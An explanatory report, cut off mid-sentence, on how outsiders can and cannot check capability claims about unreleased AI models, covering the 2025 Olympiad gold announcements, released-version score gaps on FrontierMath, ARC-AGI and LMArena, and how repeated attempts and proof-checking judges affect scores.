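# Capability claims about unreleased experimental AI models in mathematics

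## What the companies announced in 2025 and what outsiders could not test

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a given kind of task at a given level. Most such claims concern products, so outsiders can check them by giving the product the task. Others concern unreleased models, which the developer runs internally and only selected outsiders, if any, can use. The best-known cases are in mathematics. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In 2026, companies began to announce solutions to open research problems in much the same way.

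The score stopped being remarkable within a year. Two Chinese companies announced full marks for their systems at the 2026 Olympiad, and an investor who gave the same questions to four other leading models reported full marks from all four, according to the AFP story *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* in The Standard. The 2025 announcements are still worth examining because the companies, the organisers and several of the markers left accounts from which we can work out fairly exactly where outside checking stopped.

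### The contest and its marking

The Olympiad began in 1959, and each country can send up to six school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, working alone with pen and paper. Each answer is a proof, often several pages long, which markers score from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42 points. Medals depend on rank, so the cut-offs vary with the difficulty of the problems. Gold required 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. According to the IMO's *Results*, 630 students from 110 countries took part in 2025. Of these, 72 won gold, 104 won silver (from 28 points) and 145 won bronze (from 19).

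Both AI systems scored 35 points, with full marks on five problems and zero on problem 6. Many contestants had the same marks, including three of the six UK students, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Davis and Marcus, 2025) reports that only six contestants solved problem 6 completely. Evan Chen, a marker at the 2025 contest who blogs as vEnhance, found the other five problems surprisingly accessible in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). A score of 35 is therefore consistent with a wide range of ability, between solving five approachable problems and solving a very hard one. Chen would have liked to see the models attempt problems of medium difficulty, but the 2025 exam had none.

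Chen also explains how the marking works. The markers, called coordinators, try the problem themselves and then write a marking scheme before seeing any scripts. Each country's team leader reads the students' work and argues for it as strongly as they honestly can, while the coordinators try to hold everyone to the same standard. The scheme for problem 3 in 2025 was so strict that Chen several times had to call over the coordinator in charge of the problem to assure a leader that it really was that strict.

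### Reasoning models, test-time compute and Lean

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, usually with reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write out long intermediate working before it answers. This working takes computation, and the computation a model uses while working on a problem, as opposed to during training, is called test-time compute. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's first reasoning model, o1, worked for seconds, its Deep Research tool for minutes, and the Olympiad model for hours.

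Developers can also use test-time compute to run many attempts at once. The simplest method is best-of-n, in which the model makes n attempts and the one that looks best is submitted. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 97 percent for 32 attempts. On a paper with five such problems, the model would solve all five about once in 100,000 papers with one attempt at each, but about 84 percent of the time with 32 attempts at each, provided that something reliably picks out the correct proof. The selection can be made by the model itself, a person, or a scaffold, which is a program around the model that makes it check, revise or combine its attempts.

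Picking among proofs is easiest when a computer can check them. Lean, a programming language made for this, accepts a proof only if every step follows. Google DeepMind used this approach in 2024, when two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points at the Olympiad, enough for silver. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. Both companies' 2025 models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which people had to read and mark.

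How far an outsider can test a model depends on the kind of access. Anybody can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a sceptic with enough hardware can repeat an experiment indefinitely. Many commercial models are closed but public; customers send questions to the company's servers and see only the responses. In July 2025 outsiders could not even send questions to either Olympiad model. The best publicly available model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 13 points on the same Olympiad exam in a test that Davis and Marcus cite.

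### OpenAI's announcement of 19 July

The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on X that an experimental reasoning model had solved problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 International Math Olympiad (IMO). *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) preserves the text of his post. Wei wrote that the model worked "under the same rules as human contestants", with two sessions of four and a half hours, the official problem statements, and no tools or internet. He said three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and agreed unanimously on the scores, which totalled 35.

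Wei, Brown and their colleague Sheryl Hsu gave more details in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The medallists were outsiders OpenAI had hired. The team gave the model the problems at about one in the morning, after the students had finished. On problem 6, the model used a lot of computing and returned "no answer". The researchers counted this as progress because earlier models tended to produce a convincing wrong proof instead. They considered having ChatGPT tidy the five proofs but posted the originals, whose style Wei called "a little atrocious".

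They were vaguer about the method. Brown said that the system ran computation in parallel and had a multi-agent component, meaning several instances of a model working together, and that the team probably could not go into much detail. Their colleague Jerry Tworek had written that there was "very little IMO-specific work" and "no evaluation harness". The two accounts may well be compatible, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the result came from a single model and how much from the system around it. Brown also acknowledged that the team spent months collecting and curating high-quality mathematical data for training. That is consistent with a general-purpose model, but it leaves open how closely the data resembled Olympiad problems.

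Wei said it would be "several months" before anyone else could try the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "many months" in a post that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reprints. Tworek thought a release was possible by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release, would not include the new techniques.

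### Google DeepMind's announcement of 21 July

Two days later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had also solved five problems perfectly. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers. The model worked in ordinary language from the official problem statements and finished within the four and a half hours. IMO coordinators marked the proofs, which Google posted.

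Luong and Lockhart disclosed more than OpenAI about how they had prepared their system. They trained it further on data for multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving, gave it a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems to its instructions. Students spend years on similar preparation, so this was not improper, but the result is for a system that Google had prepared for this contest. Google planned to give a version of the model to trusted testers, including mathematicians, and then to subscribers of its Google AI Ultra plan.

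The record that each company left in July 2025 was as follows.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Five, public and unedited | Five, public |
| Markers | Former medallists whom OpenAI hired | IMO coordinators |
| Attempts per problem | Parallel computation; no number | Parallel exploration; no number |
| Computing and cost | "Hours" of work; no figures | Within 4.5 hours; no figures |
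| Training data | Curated mathematics; data not public | Reasoning and proof data; data not public |
| Instructions to the model | Not public | General hints; text not public |
| Access to the model | None for months | A version for testers, then subscribers |

Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* reports that Brown acknowledged high computing demands but did not give the cost. Davis and Marcus, a computer scientist and a cognitive scientist at New York University, asked both companies for the cost per problem, details of the systems' design and training, and evidence of how they performed on other tasks. They also asked what each system had done with problem 6. OpenAI answered the question about problem 6, but Luong and Lockhart did not describe their system's attempt.

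### What the official grading certified

Google claimed that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" its results by the criteria they apply to students. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed the 35 points and praised the solutions as clear and precise. Google added in a note at the foot of the announcement that the IMO had found the submitted answers complete and correct, but that its review did not extend to "validating our system, processes, or underlying model".

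Dolinar gave the same caveat for all the companies, that the IMO could not validate their methods, "including the amount of compute used or whether there was any human involvement", or whether anyone could reproduce the results. The mathematician Emily Riehl quotes this caveat in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. Davis and Marcus write that Deep Think ran under the IMO's supervision. That is hard to reconcile with either statement, and it is safer to assume that Google ran its own model and handed over the output.

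Some coordinators objected even to the word "officially". One coordinator's blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from marking through channels that the contest's officials have endorsed. Another coordinator's post, *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, described company representatives going round the closing party with laptops and asking for verdicts on the spot. Such verdicts are made without the confidential marking scheme, the team leader's input or the discussion among coordinators that keeps marks consistent. The second coordinator also knew of no formal rules or parameters for AI entries. Neither post names the company with the laptops, and Google's proofs may have been read in a more orderly way.

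The objection matters less here because both companies reported seven points on five problems and zero on the other. Marking schemes and long discussions are most useful for partial solutions, where graders must decide whether to deduct one point or five for a gap. A competent reader can recognise a complete proof without a scheme, which supports the grades from OpenAI's hired medallists as much as those from Google's coordinators.

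Because these rules were missing, outsiders had less information about what happened before the companies submitted their answers. Myers (2025) had outlined a protocol in the Lean community's online chat a little over two weeks before the exam. Under it, the coordinators who marked the students' work on a problem would also mark the AI's, and an AI that made many attempts would choose for itself which ones to submit, rather than "producing 100 attempts at a problem and humans selecting the best". By 2026 the organisers had moved some way in this direction. AFP reported that they released the problems to companies only after the students' exam and set a time limit for submissions, and Xiaohongshu, an entrant, said that human intervention was strictly prohibited. Organisers can enforce a deadline from outside, but a ban on human help is harder to police when the company runs the model, and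 a deadline doesn't limit how many machines work at once.

### Answer, conditions and general ability

A capability claim can be split into three parts, and the evidence for each is very different. The first is that the output is correct. The second is that the system produced it in the way the company described. The third is that the system would do as well on other tasks of the same kind.

The correctness of the proofs in the two announcements is equally well supported, and that support depends little on the official grading. The proofs are public, so anyone with the training can read them without access to either model. One commenter under the coordinator's post went through the solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected full marks for all three, despite finding OpenAI's proof for problem 4 long and circular. Davis and Marcus accepted all ten proofs as correct but complained about the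 quality of OpenAI's, which turned the geometry problem into more than 300 lines of algebra.

Outsiders must rely almost entirely on the companies' word for the test conditions, including the time limit, the absence of tools and human help, the number of attempts, and who or what chose among them. Wei watched the model's partial progress through the night and checked proofs by hand before the medallists saw them, while Hsu kept the systems stable. Nothing suggests that either of them intervened, but outsiders have only their account.

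The mathematician Terence Tao explained why such details matter with a thought experiment about a human team of six students. The students could get days instead of hours, or a machine that speeds up time for them. Their leader could rewrite the questions, suggest promising approaches, or allow textbooks and computer algebra. All six could work on one problem together, or each could hand in a solution and have the leader submit only the best. A team that does badly could withdraw without anyone hearing of it. The students still write every solution, yet a team that might not reliably win bronze under exam rules could reliably win gold under some of these changes. Tao said that his point did not concern any single result. Still, parallel attempts by a model resemble the students working together or submitting only their best solution, and four and a half hours on an unknown number of processors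 may not be the same limit as four and a half hours for one student.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's point but argues that it changes little. It argues that nearly all high school students would still score close to zero with most of that help, and that a test shouldn't forbid running many copies at once, since an AI system can do so in ordinary use. This seems right if the question is whether any machine could write such proofs in 2025. But the undisclosed conditions are most of what one would need to know to compare OpenAI's model with Google's, or either with a student, or to guess what a proof would cost a paying user.

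OpenAI made its largest claims about the model's general ability, which outsiders were least able to check. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Hsu described nearly everything in the project as general-purpose and said that OpenAI was already applying it beyond mathematics. Wei told Sequoia Capital that the model did even better in internal tests on problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. Brown said that the model could not solve a research problem from a Stanford professor, but did recognise that it had failed. These accounts all describe tests that nobody else saw. Davis and Marcus saw little reason to assume that unknown techniques would carry over to other problems, and they thought the odd, muttering style of OpenAI's proofs hinted at something other than a standard language model. Google, which had tuned its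 system and instructions towards the Olympiad, claimed less generality for its result.

Even careful marking of six problems from a single contest cannot establish how a system would do on another six. To test that, outsiders need access to the model or something close to it. Google soon gave its paying subscribers a version of Deep Think that performed at bronze level.

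## Tests of the versions that were released

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, eleven days after announcing its gold-medal score. Only subscribers to its $250-a-month plan could use it, as Willison noted in *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025). Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, first announced it as the model that had won gold. He then corrected himself in a second post, also reprinted in Willison (2025), saying that subscribers were getting a variation that was "faster and more optimized for daily use" and that a group of mathematicians would get the full gold model.

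Anyone willing to pay could now test a model closely related to an Olympiad model. How much such a test shows about the announced model depends on the size and cause of the release gap, which is the difference in score between an announced model and its released version on the same test.

### Google's own comparison

According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the gold model takes hours on a complex problem, while the released version is faster and reached bronze level on the 2025 Olympiad in internal evaluations. The company's benchmark table, which appears in TechRepublic's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google’s Most Advanced AI Model to Date*, lists the released version's score as 60.7 percent, or 25.5 of 42 points. Markers award whole points, so the half point suggests that Google averaged several runs. The gold model scored 35 points (83.3 percent), 9.5 more than the released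 version.

In the same table, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard model for which subscribers can turn on Deep Think, scored 31.6 percent. The released version of Deep Think therefore scored roughly midway between a model anyone could use and the one that won gold.

Six problems are a small test, and Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions on many more in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. Their team at Google DeepMind built a set of Olympiad-style tests while preparing for the contest. The set has 400 problems with short answers, which experts altered so that a model could not simply recall them, and 60 problems that require a proof. Human experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7.

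| Test | Gold model | Released version | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Olympiad (6 problems) | 83.3% | 60.7% | 22.6 |
| Short answers (400) | 80.0% | 71.8% | 8.2 |
| Basic proofs (30) | 89.0% | 83.8% | 5.2 |
| Advanced proofs (30) | 65.7% | 37.6% | 28.1 |
| – newly written (18) | 61.1% | 31.7% | 29.4 |
| – altered from the 2024 Olympiad (6) | 76.2% | 40.5% | 35.7 |
| – from the 2025 US Olympiad (6) | 69.0% | 52.4% | 16.6 |

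The gap between the gold model and the released version is larger on harder problems. The five-point gap on the 30 basic proofs could easily be due to chance, but on the 18 advanced problems that Olympiad medallists wrote for the test, the gold model earned almost twice as many marks. Most of the gap in short answers came from combinatorics, where the gold model got 20 more of the 100 problems right, compared with 13 more of the other 300.

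These figures probably overstate the gold model's ability a little. Google used the advanced proofs to decide which of its internal systems were most promising, and experts graded the output of 170 of those systems. The best scorer among many systems on one set of problems tends to have been partly lucky on that set. This bias doesn't affect the 2025 Olympiad, whose problems were new when the gold model attempted them, and the gap there was still more than 20 points.

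The gap nearly disappeared when Luong and colleagues had models sort 1,000 finished proofs into four grades. The released version chose the right grade 52.5 percent of the time and the gold model 50.2 percent, although the gold model's errors were slightly smaller on average. So the gold model was far better at producing hard proofs but not clearly better at grading them. One would expect this if it mainly searched longer or more widely, though different training could have the same effect.

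### Epoch AI's study

Google produced all of those scores for the released version. The fullest outside test is Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also created FrontierMath, a benchmark of 350 mathematics problems with short answers, usually a number or a formula. Tiers 1–3 contain 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate work to early-career research, and Tier 4 contains 50 much harder ones. Only twelve problems were public, and Google had no access to the others. Google commissioned the study, but Epoch kept editorial control.

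Epoch normally tests a model through an API, which lets a program send it questions, and gives it a scaffold for running Python code and submitting an answer. Deep Think had no API at the time, so four evaluators typed all 350 problems into the Gemini app over several days, each with the same short instructions and no follow-up. They took a screenshot each time to show that Deep Think was switched on, and a colleague checked the screenshots. If the app returned nothing, they tried again up to ten times; nine problems never got a response. The app gave Deep Think its own code execution and web search, neither of which the gold model had at the Olympiad.

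Deep Think scored 29 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 10 percent on Tier 4, both records. Epoch had asked for each answer as a short Python function, but it gave credit for nine correct answers that broke the format. Strict marking would have lowered the first score by about three percentage points and the second by about two, so a choice about marking can change a score as much as a new model does. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, another test run by hand, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro soon beat the Tier 4 record by one problem, scoring 13 percent. Epoch did not consider the difference statistically significant.

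Epoch attributed the progress mainly to better background knowledge and more precise calculation. The mathematicians who wrote the Tier 1–3 problems also rated how much knowledge, precision and creativity each one needed. Deep Think did worse on problems rated high for knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) and precision (−0.24). The correlation with creativity was weaker (−0.09), and none of the three is strong. A model can also get a research-level answer without the understanding the problem's author had in mind. One problem requires a formula from a recent paper about a method of sorting lists. In some attempts, Deep Think gave the formula but credited it to the wrong paper. In others, it computed the quantity for small cases, guessed the pattern and extrapolated correctly, without a proof.

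Epoch did not run the gold model, so its FrontierMath scores measure only the released version, not the gap between the two. Epoch also argued that the Olympiad score of 61 percent was weak evidence either way. The 2025 Olympiad had no problems of intermediate difficulty between the five easier ones, which every gold-level AI system solved, and problem 6, which none did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already earned substantial partial credit on three of the five, so Epoch saw little of interest in the remaining room for improvement.

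That is a convincing judgement of the limits of Deep Think's ability, but the score is more useful as a sign of reliability. The released version must have lost at least 9.5 of the 35 points available on the five easier problems, which is more than a quarter of the points the gold model earned.

#### Two problems from 2024

Epoch chose two problems from the 2024 Olympiad to make up for the lack of medium-difficulty problems in 2025, and gave each to Deep Think ten times. Deep Think failed all twenty attempts. Evan Chen, the marker who had regretted that lack, rates the two problems 35 and 40 on his published difficulty scale, and the hardest two problems of 2025 25 and 50. Both 2024 problems were public before Deep Think's training data ended, so a correct solution might have been recall, but the failures are still informative.

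In one problem, a snail called Turbo must cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Turbo returns to the start whenever he meets a monster, but remembers where it was. The smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing is, surprisingly, three. Deep Think gave that answer in four of ten tries, each time with completely wrong reasoning, and answered 2,022 in another four. A benchmark that checked only final answers would have scored it at 40 percent.

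The other problem is to find how many different values a certain expression can take for functions that satisfy an either-or equation. The correct answer is 2. In nine of its ten attempts, Deep Think answered 1, often after inventing a citation for a false step. In the remaining attempt, it found an example with two values but made up the result it needed to rule out a third.

Ten failures at a problem don't show that a model cannot solve it. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that an internal version of Deep Think from January 2026 solved the snail problem completely when Google gave it a great deal of computing power. They caution that its training data may have included the 2024 problems. The version Epoch tested may have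 had the same advantage and still failed, which suggests that exposure alone was not enough.

#### The two mathematicians

Epoch also paid two professional mathematicians to try Deep Think on their own work. Paata Ivanisvili gave it eight challenging problems from his research, often in long conversations. It summarised one of his technical papers well, and for a recently solved problem it proposed a plausible strategy and identified the main obstacle. But in six of the eight cases it cited works that did not exist or did not contain the stated result. He found GPT-5 Pro considerably better at citing sources on the same problems, and concluded that he would have to check every Deep Think reference by hand.

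Dan Romik asked Deep Think to look for mistakes in a graduate textbook he had written. Many of the mistakes it reported weren't real, apparently because it misread the PDF, but it caught a logical error in the commentary on one proof. It also proved a lemma from number theory correctly and wrote a survey of a famous open problem that cited a recent paper Romik hadn't known about. The survey had no original ideas for solving the problem. Romik also set two problems of his own at about Tier 4 difficulty. Deep Think solved one by connecting it to known techniques. It failed to solve the other, which Romik thought needed more originality and which the older, smaller o3-mini had once solved.

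Both men thought the released version was a helpful assistant, roughly as good as the best public models. Their reports cover far more of a mathematician's work than an exam score can, but each is based on tasks that one person chose, and neither man compared the released version with the gold model.

### When the public version reached gold

Google released the next generation, Gemini 3 Deep Think, to subscribers on 4 December 2025. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, wrote that it built on variants of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that had reached a gold-medal standard, but she gave no Olympiad score for the new version. Some readers missed the distinction, including Neowin, whose *Gemini 3 Deep Think Mode delivers state-of-the-art performance for Gemini Ultra subscribers* said that Google had now released its gold-medal model to the public.

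In February 2026, about seven months after the original result, Google released the first public version for which it reported a gold-level score on the 2025 problems. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced the upgrade, which subscribers could use the same day. Google measured this score too. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), the company ran all six problems four times and averaged the results, and independent experts judged the answers against reference solutions.

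Averaging four runs is a better test of reliability than a single run. However, the problems and many solutions had been online since July, and Feng and colleagues declined to claim that the 2025 problems were strictly unseen even for their internal January model. The February result is good evidence that customers could buy gold-level performance on the 2025 problems, but weaker evidence about performance on a new set. It also cannot show that the February product was the same system as the July model, and Google says it was not, because the company had kept training the model in between.

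### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

A similar gap had appeared before the Olympiad. In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said o3 had scored over 25 percent on FrontierMath in internal tests with "aggressive test-time compute settings". The next-best model scored about 2 percent, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

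OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own result of about 10 percent, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI’s o3* (2025).

Chen's wording had been accurate, and OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's possible explanations. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold or more test-time compute. It had also tested on 180 problems from a November 2024 edition of the benchmark, while Epoch used 290 from a February 2025 edition. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed, according to Gülen's *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025).

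The newer edition probably kept most of the older problems. If it did, the change of test set can't account for the whole gap. The released o3 solved 10 percent of the 290 problems, or about 29. Even if all 29 came from the older 180, it would have scored only 16 percent on that older set. At least nine points of the difference must then come from the model or the way OpenAI ran it.

OpenAI could also have trained its models on the benchmark's solutions, even by accident. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and has the statements and solutions for all but 50 that Epoch held back. Epoch later wrote in its Deep Think study that OpenAI's models had not done significantly better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI held. That result counts against such training having raised the scores, although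 a set of about 50 problems would reveal only a fairly large effect.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

The record is more detailed for another test, ARC-AGI-1, because the same outside organisation measured both versions. The test consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Most people find them easy. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the test, tried the unreleased o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles in December 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the results. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), published that April, gives the foundation's scores for the released model.

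| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased o3 (preview) | 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| Unreleased o3 (preview) | 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Released o3 | Low reasoning | 41% | $1.22 (on ARC-AGI-2) |
| Released o3 | Medium reasoning | 53% | $2.52 (on ARC-AGI-2) |

The costs for the released model are for ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor on which it scored below 3 percent, so they only roughly indicate what it cost to run on the older puzzles. The costs for the preview are estimates, because OpenAI never sold it. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that in spring 2025 ARC Prize used the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, as a proxy and thought the larger run might have cost about $30,000 a task. ARC Prize later used the price of o3-pro instead, which lowered the estimate for the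 same computation to $4,560.

With 6 samples per puzzle, the preview processed 33.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) over the 100 puzzles, or about 56,000 per sample. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, it processed 5.7 billion, again about 56,000 per sample. The preview therefore used the extra computing to make about 170 times as many attempts, rather than longer ones. With these attempts and whatever method OpenAI used to combine them, it solved 12 more of the 100 puzzles.

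The number of attempts may therefore explain the difference between the preview's two scores, but it does not explain why the released model scored much lower than even the cheaper run. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, adapted for chat and products, and that it did not offer the preview's level of computing. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1's public training set, but said it had not trained the released version on them directly. ARC Prize never tested a version of the preview without that training. All these differences favor the preview, so no one can tell from the published scores how much each contributed to the gap.

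ARC Prize did not get a complete result from the released model's highest setting, which returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got most of those right, but answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first, and ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard. The medium setting returned 93 answers, and the seven missing ones counted as wrong. Customers would experience these failures to return an answer too, but they are weak evidence of what the model could have solved.

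The best scores are now 99 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 96 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to Epoch AI's page *Llama 4 Maverick*. ARC Prize still excludes expensive runs from its rankings. It ranked the preview's cheaper run but not the $456,000 one, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

The best-known gap of April 2025, between the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta advertised and the one it released, had little to do with computing. When Meta released the open-weight model, its head of generative AI advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version", in a post that Willison (2025) reprints. LMArena is a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. People could not download the version that Meta had entered. LMArena said that Meta should have made clear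 that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it changed its rules, according to a statement in Willison (2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and many emoticons, as The Decoder's *Meta’s Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked below several older models. Outsiders could quickly establish that Meta had trained the two versions for different purposes because they had both the released weights and a record of the experimental version's answers.

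### How the number of attempts creates a gap

The most obvious possible explanation for the gap between the released Deep Think and the gold model is the number of attempts. The gold model ran for hours and explored solutions in parallel, while an app has to answer customers fairly quickly and at a tolerable cost.

The model in the earlier example solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, so it has about a 97 percent chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts. A customer who gets one attempt per problem will see it fail nine times out of ten. Its developer, using the same trained parameters and 32 attempts, will almost always get a correct proof but must then find it among the others. On average only 3.2 of the 32 are correct, so choosing one at random brings the success rate back to 10 percent.

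Suppose instead that the system checks its proofs with a judge that is right 85 percent of the time, for correct and incorrect proofs alike. The judge will accept about 2.7 of the 3.2 correct proofs and about 4.3 of the 28.8 incorrect ones, so an accepted proof picked at random has a 39 percent chance of being correct. Making 1,000 attempts would not raise this chance, because the proportions stay the same. A judge that is right 95 percent of the time would raise it to 68 percent, and one that is right 99 percent of the time to 92 percent. In this example, most of the benefit of many attempts depends on the judge's accuracy.

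The assumed 85 percent is realistic for the period. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people mark more than 5,000 proofs by AI models, then had models judge a sample of them. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the human verdict 84 percent of the time and GPT-5 89 percent, while two human judges agreed with each other 90 percent of the time. Most models judged their own proofs less accurately than those of other models, which is a disadvantage for a system that has to choose among its own attempts. The released o3 correctly judged 77 percent of its own proofs and 85 to 88 percent of those by three other models.

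Dekoninck and colleagues also tested best-of-n directly by having o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard competition problems and then choose one. A single attempt was correct 26 percent of the time. When o4-mini judged each proof separately, by a verdict or a mark out of seven, the rate rose to 36 percent and stopped rising after about five attempts. When it compared the proofs in pairs in a tournament, the rate reached 47 percent and was still rising at eight attempts. The advantage of tournaments may not be general, since *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) compares them with the average of 32 separate judgements per proof and finds no clear winner across models and sets of problems.

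The other assumption that can fail is that repeated attempts at a problem are independent. A model that scores 10 percent on a benchmark may solve every problem one time in ten, or it may solve a tenth of the problems every time and the others never. Only the first model would solve many more problems if given more attempts. Real models lie in between. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times, and *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* concludes that another 100 attempts would not solve many new problems. Across these runs and those of many other models, 57 percent of the problems had been solved at least once by October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

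### Telling the causes apart

Besides making fewer attempts, a released version may use less computation on each one, run in a different scaffold, or have had further training for everyday use. The testers may also have changed the problems or the marking. Several of these usually change at once, and a single pair of scores isn't enough to separate their effects.

The cleanest evidence about the effect of test-time compute comes from scoring one fixed model at many compute levels. Feng and colleagues did this for versions of Deep Think on the 30 advanced proofs, with no tools, one run per problem at each level, and experts marking the results. Scores rose substantially as compute increased by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. Training had a separate effect, as the internal model of January 2026 needed only about a hundredth of the compute to match the July 2025 model. *Accelerating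 Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) shows the January model ahead throughout the range, with a peak of about 90 percent.

The same method would settle much of the question about the August release, which scored 37.6 percent on those 30 problems. If the gold model falls to about that level when Google limits it to the computing used in the app, less computing is enough to explain the gap. If it still does much better, Google must have changed something else, probably the training. Google could run the comparison with an afternoon of computing and a few days of marking, but outsiders can't because they would need the gold model and the app's computing budget.

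Scaffolds are easier to test from outside, since anyone can put a public model into a new one. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reported a gold-level result from Gemini 2.5 Pro using a scaffold that Luong and colleagues later included in their comparison. There it raised the model's score from 55 to 70 percent on the basic proofs and from 18 to 25 percent on the advanced ones, but made almost no difference on the 18 newly written problems (16 to 17.5 percent). Google's research agent, Aletheia, passes each Deep Think solution to a separate checking step and sends it back for repair if necessary. Aletheia scored 95 percent on the advanced proofs, higher than Deep Think scored with the same underlying model at any level of computing that Feng and colleagues tried. A good scaffold can thus add several points, and sometimes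 many more, without changing the trained parameters.

Someone would have to run both sets of parameters in the same scaffold, with the same amount of computing and the same problems, to isolate the effect of training for everyday use. Only the companies could do that for o3 and Deep Think. A changed test set is the easiest cause to rule out, because anyone could recalculate both scores on the shared problems if results were published for each problem. Those results would also show how much of the gap comes from two or three problems, which matters for a test as short as the Olympiad.

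Outsiders can test a public model without the company's help by allowing it more attempts and improving the scaffold around it, then measuring how far its score rises. A gold-level result would show that the announced performance did not require an unreleased model. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the unreleased model might be better or the outsiders' scaffold might be worse than the company's.

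## Recreating the results with models anyone can use

Within days of the July 2025 announcements, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved the same five Olympiad problems as the two unreleased models. Other researchers later reached that level with a model whose parameters anyone can download. In October 2026 mathematicians re-proved a theorem that had come from an internal OpenAI model.

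Because recreations use different systems, they can't show how a company's own run went.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checking loop

The usual baseline comes from *MathArena*, which tests models on new competition problems as soon as they appear, before the problems can get into training data. On the 2025 Olympiad, with best-of-32 selection, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 percent and xAI's Grok-4 scored 21.4 percent. GPT-5, which came out after the contest, scored 38.1 percent. Gemini's result is about 13 of 42 points, well short of bronze, as Gizmodo pointed out. That result is an average, however, and Epoch AI noted in a commentary on the contest that the best of four Gemini entries solved the hardest of the five problems that the gold models solved.

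Huang and Yang used the same model but put it in a loop:

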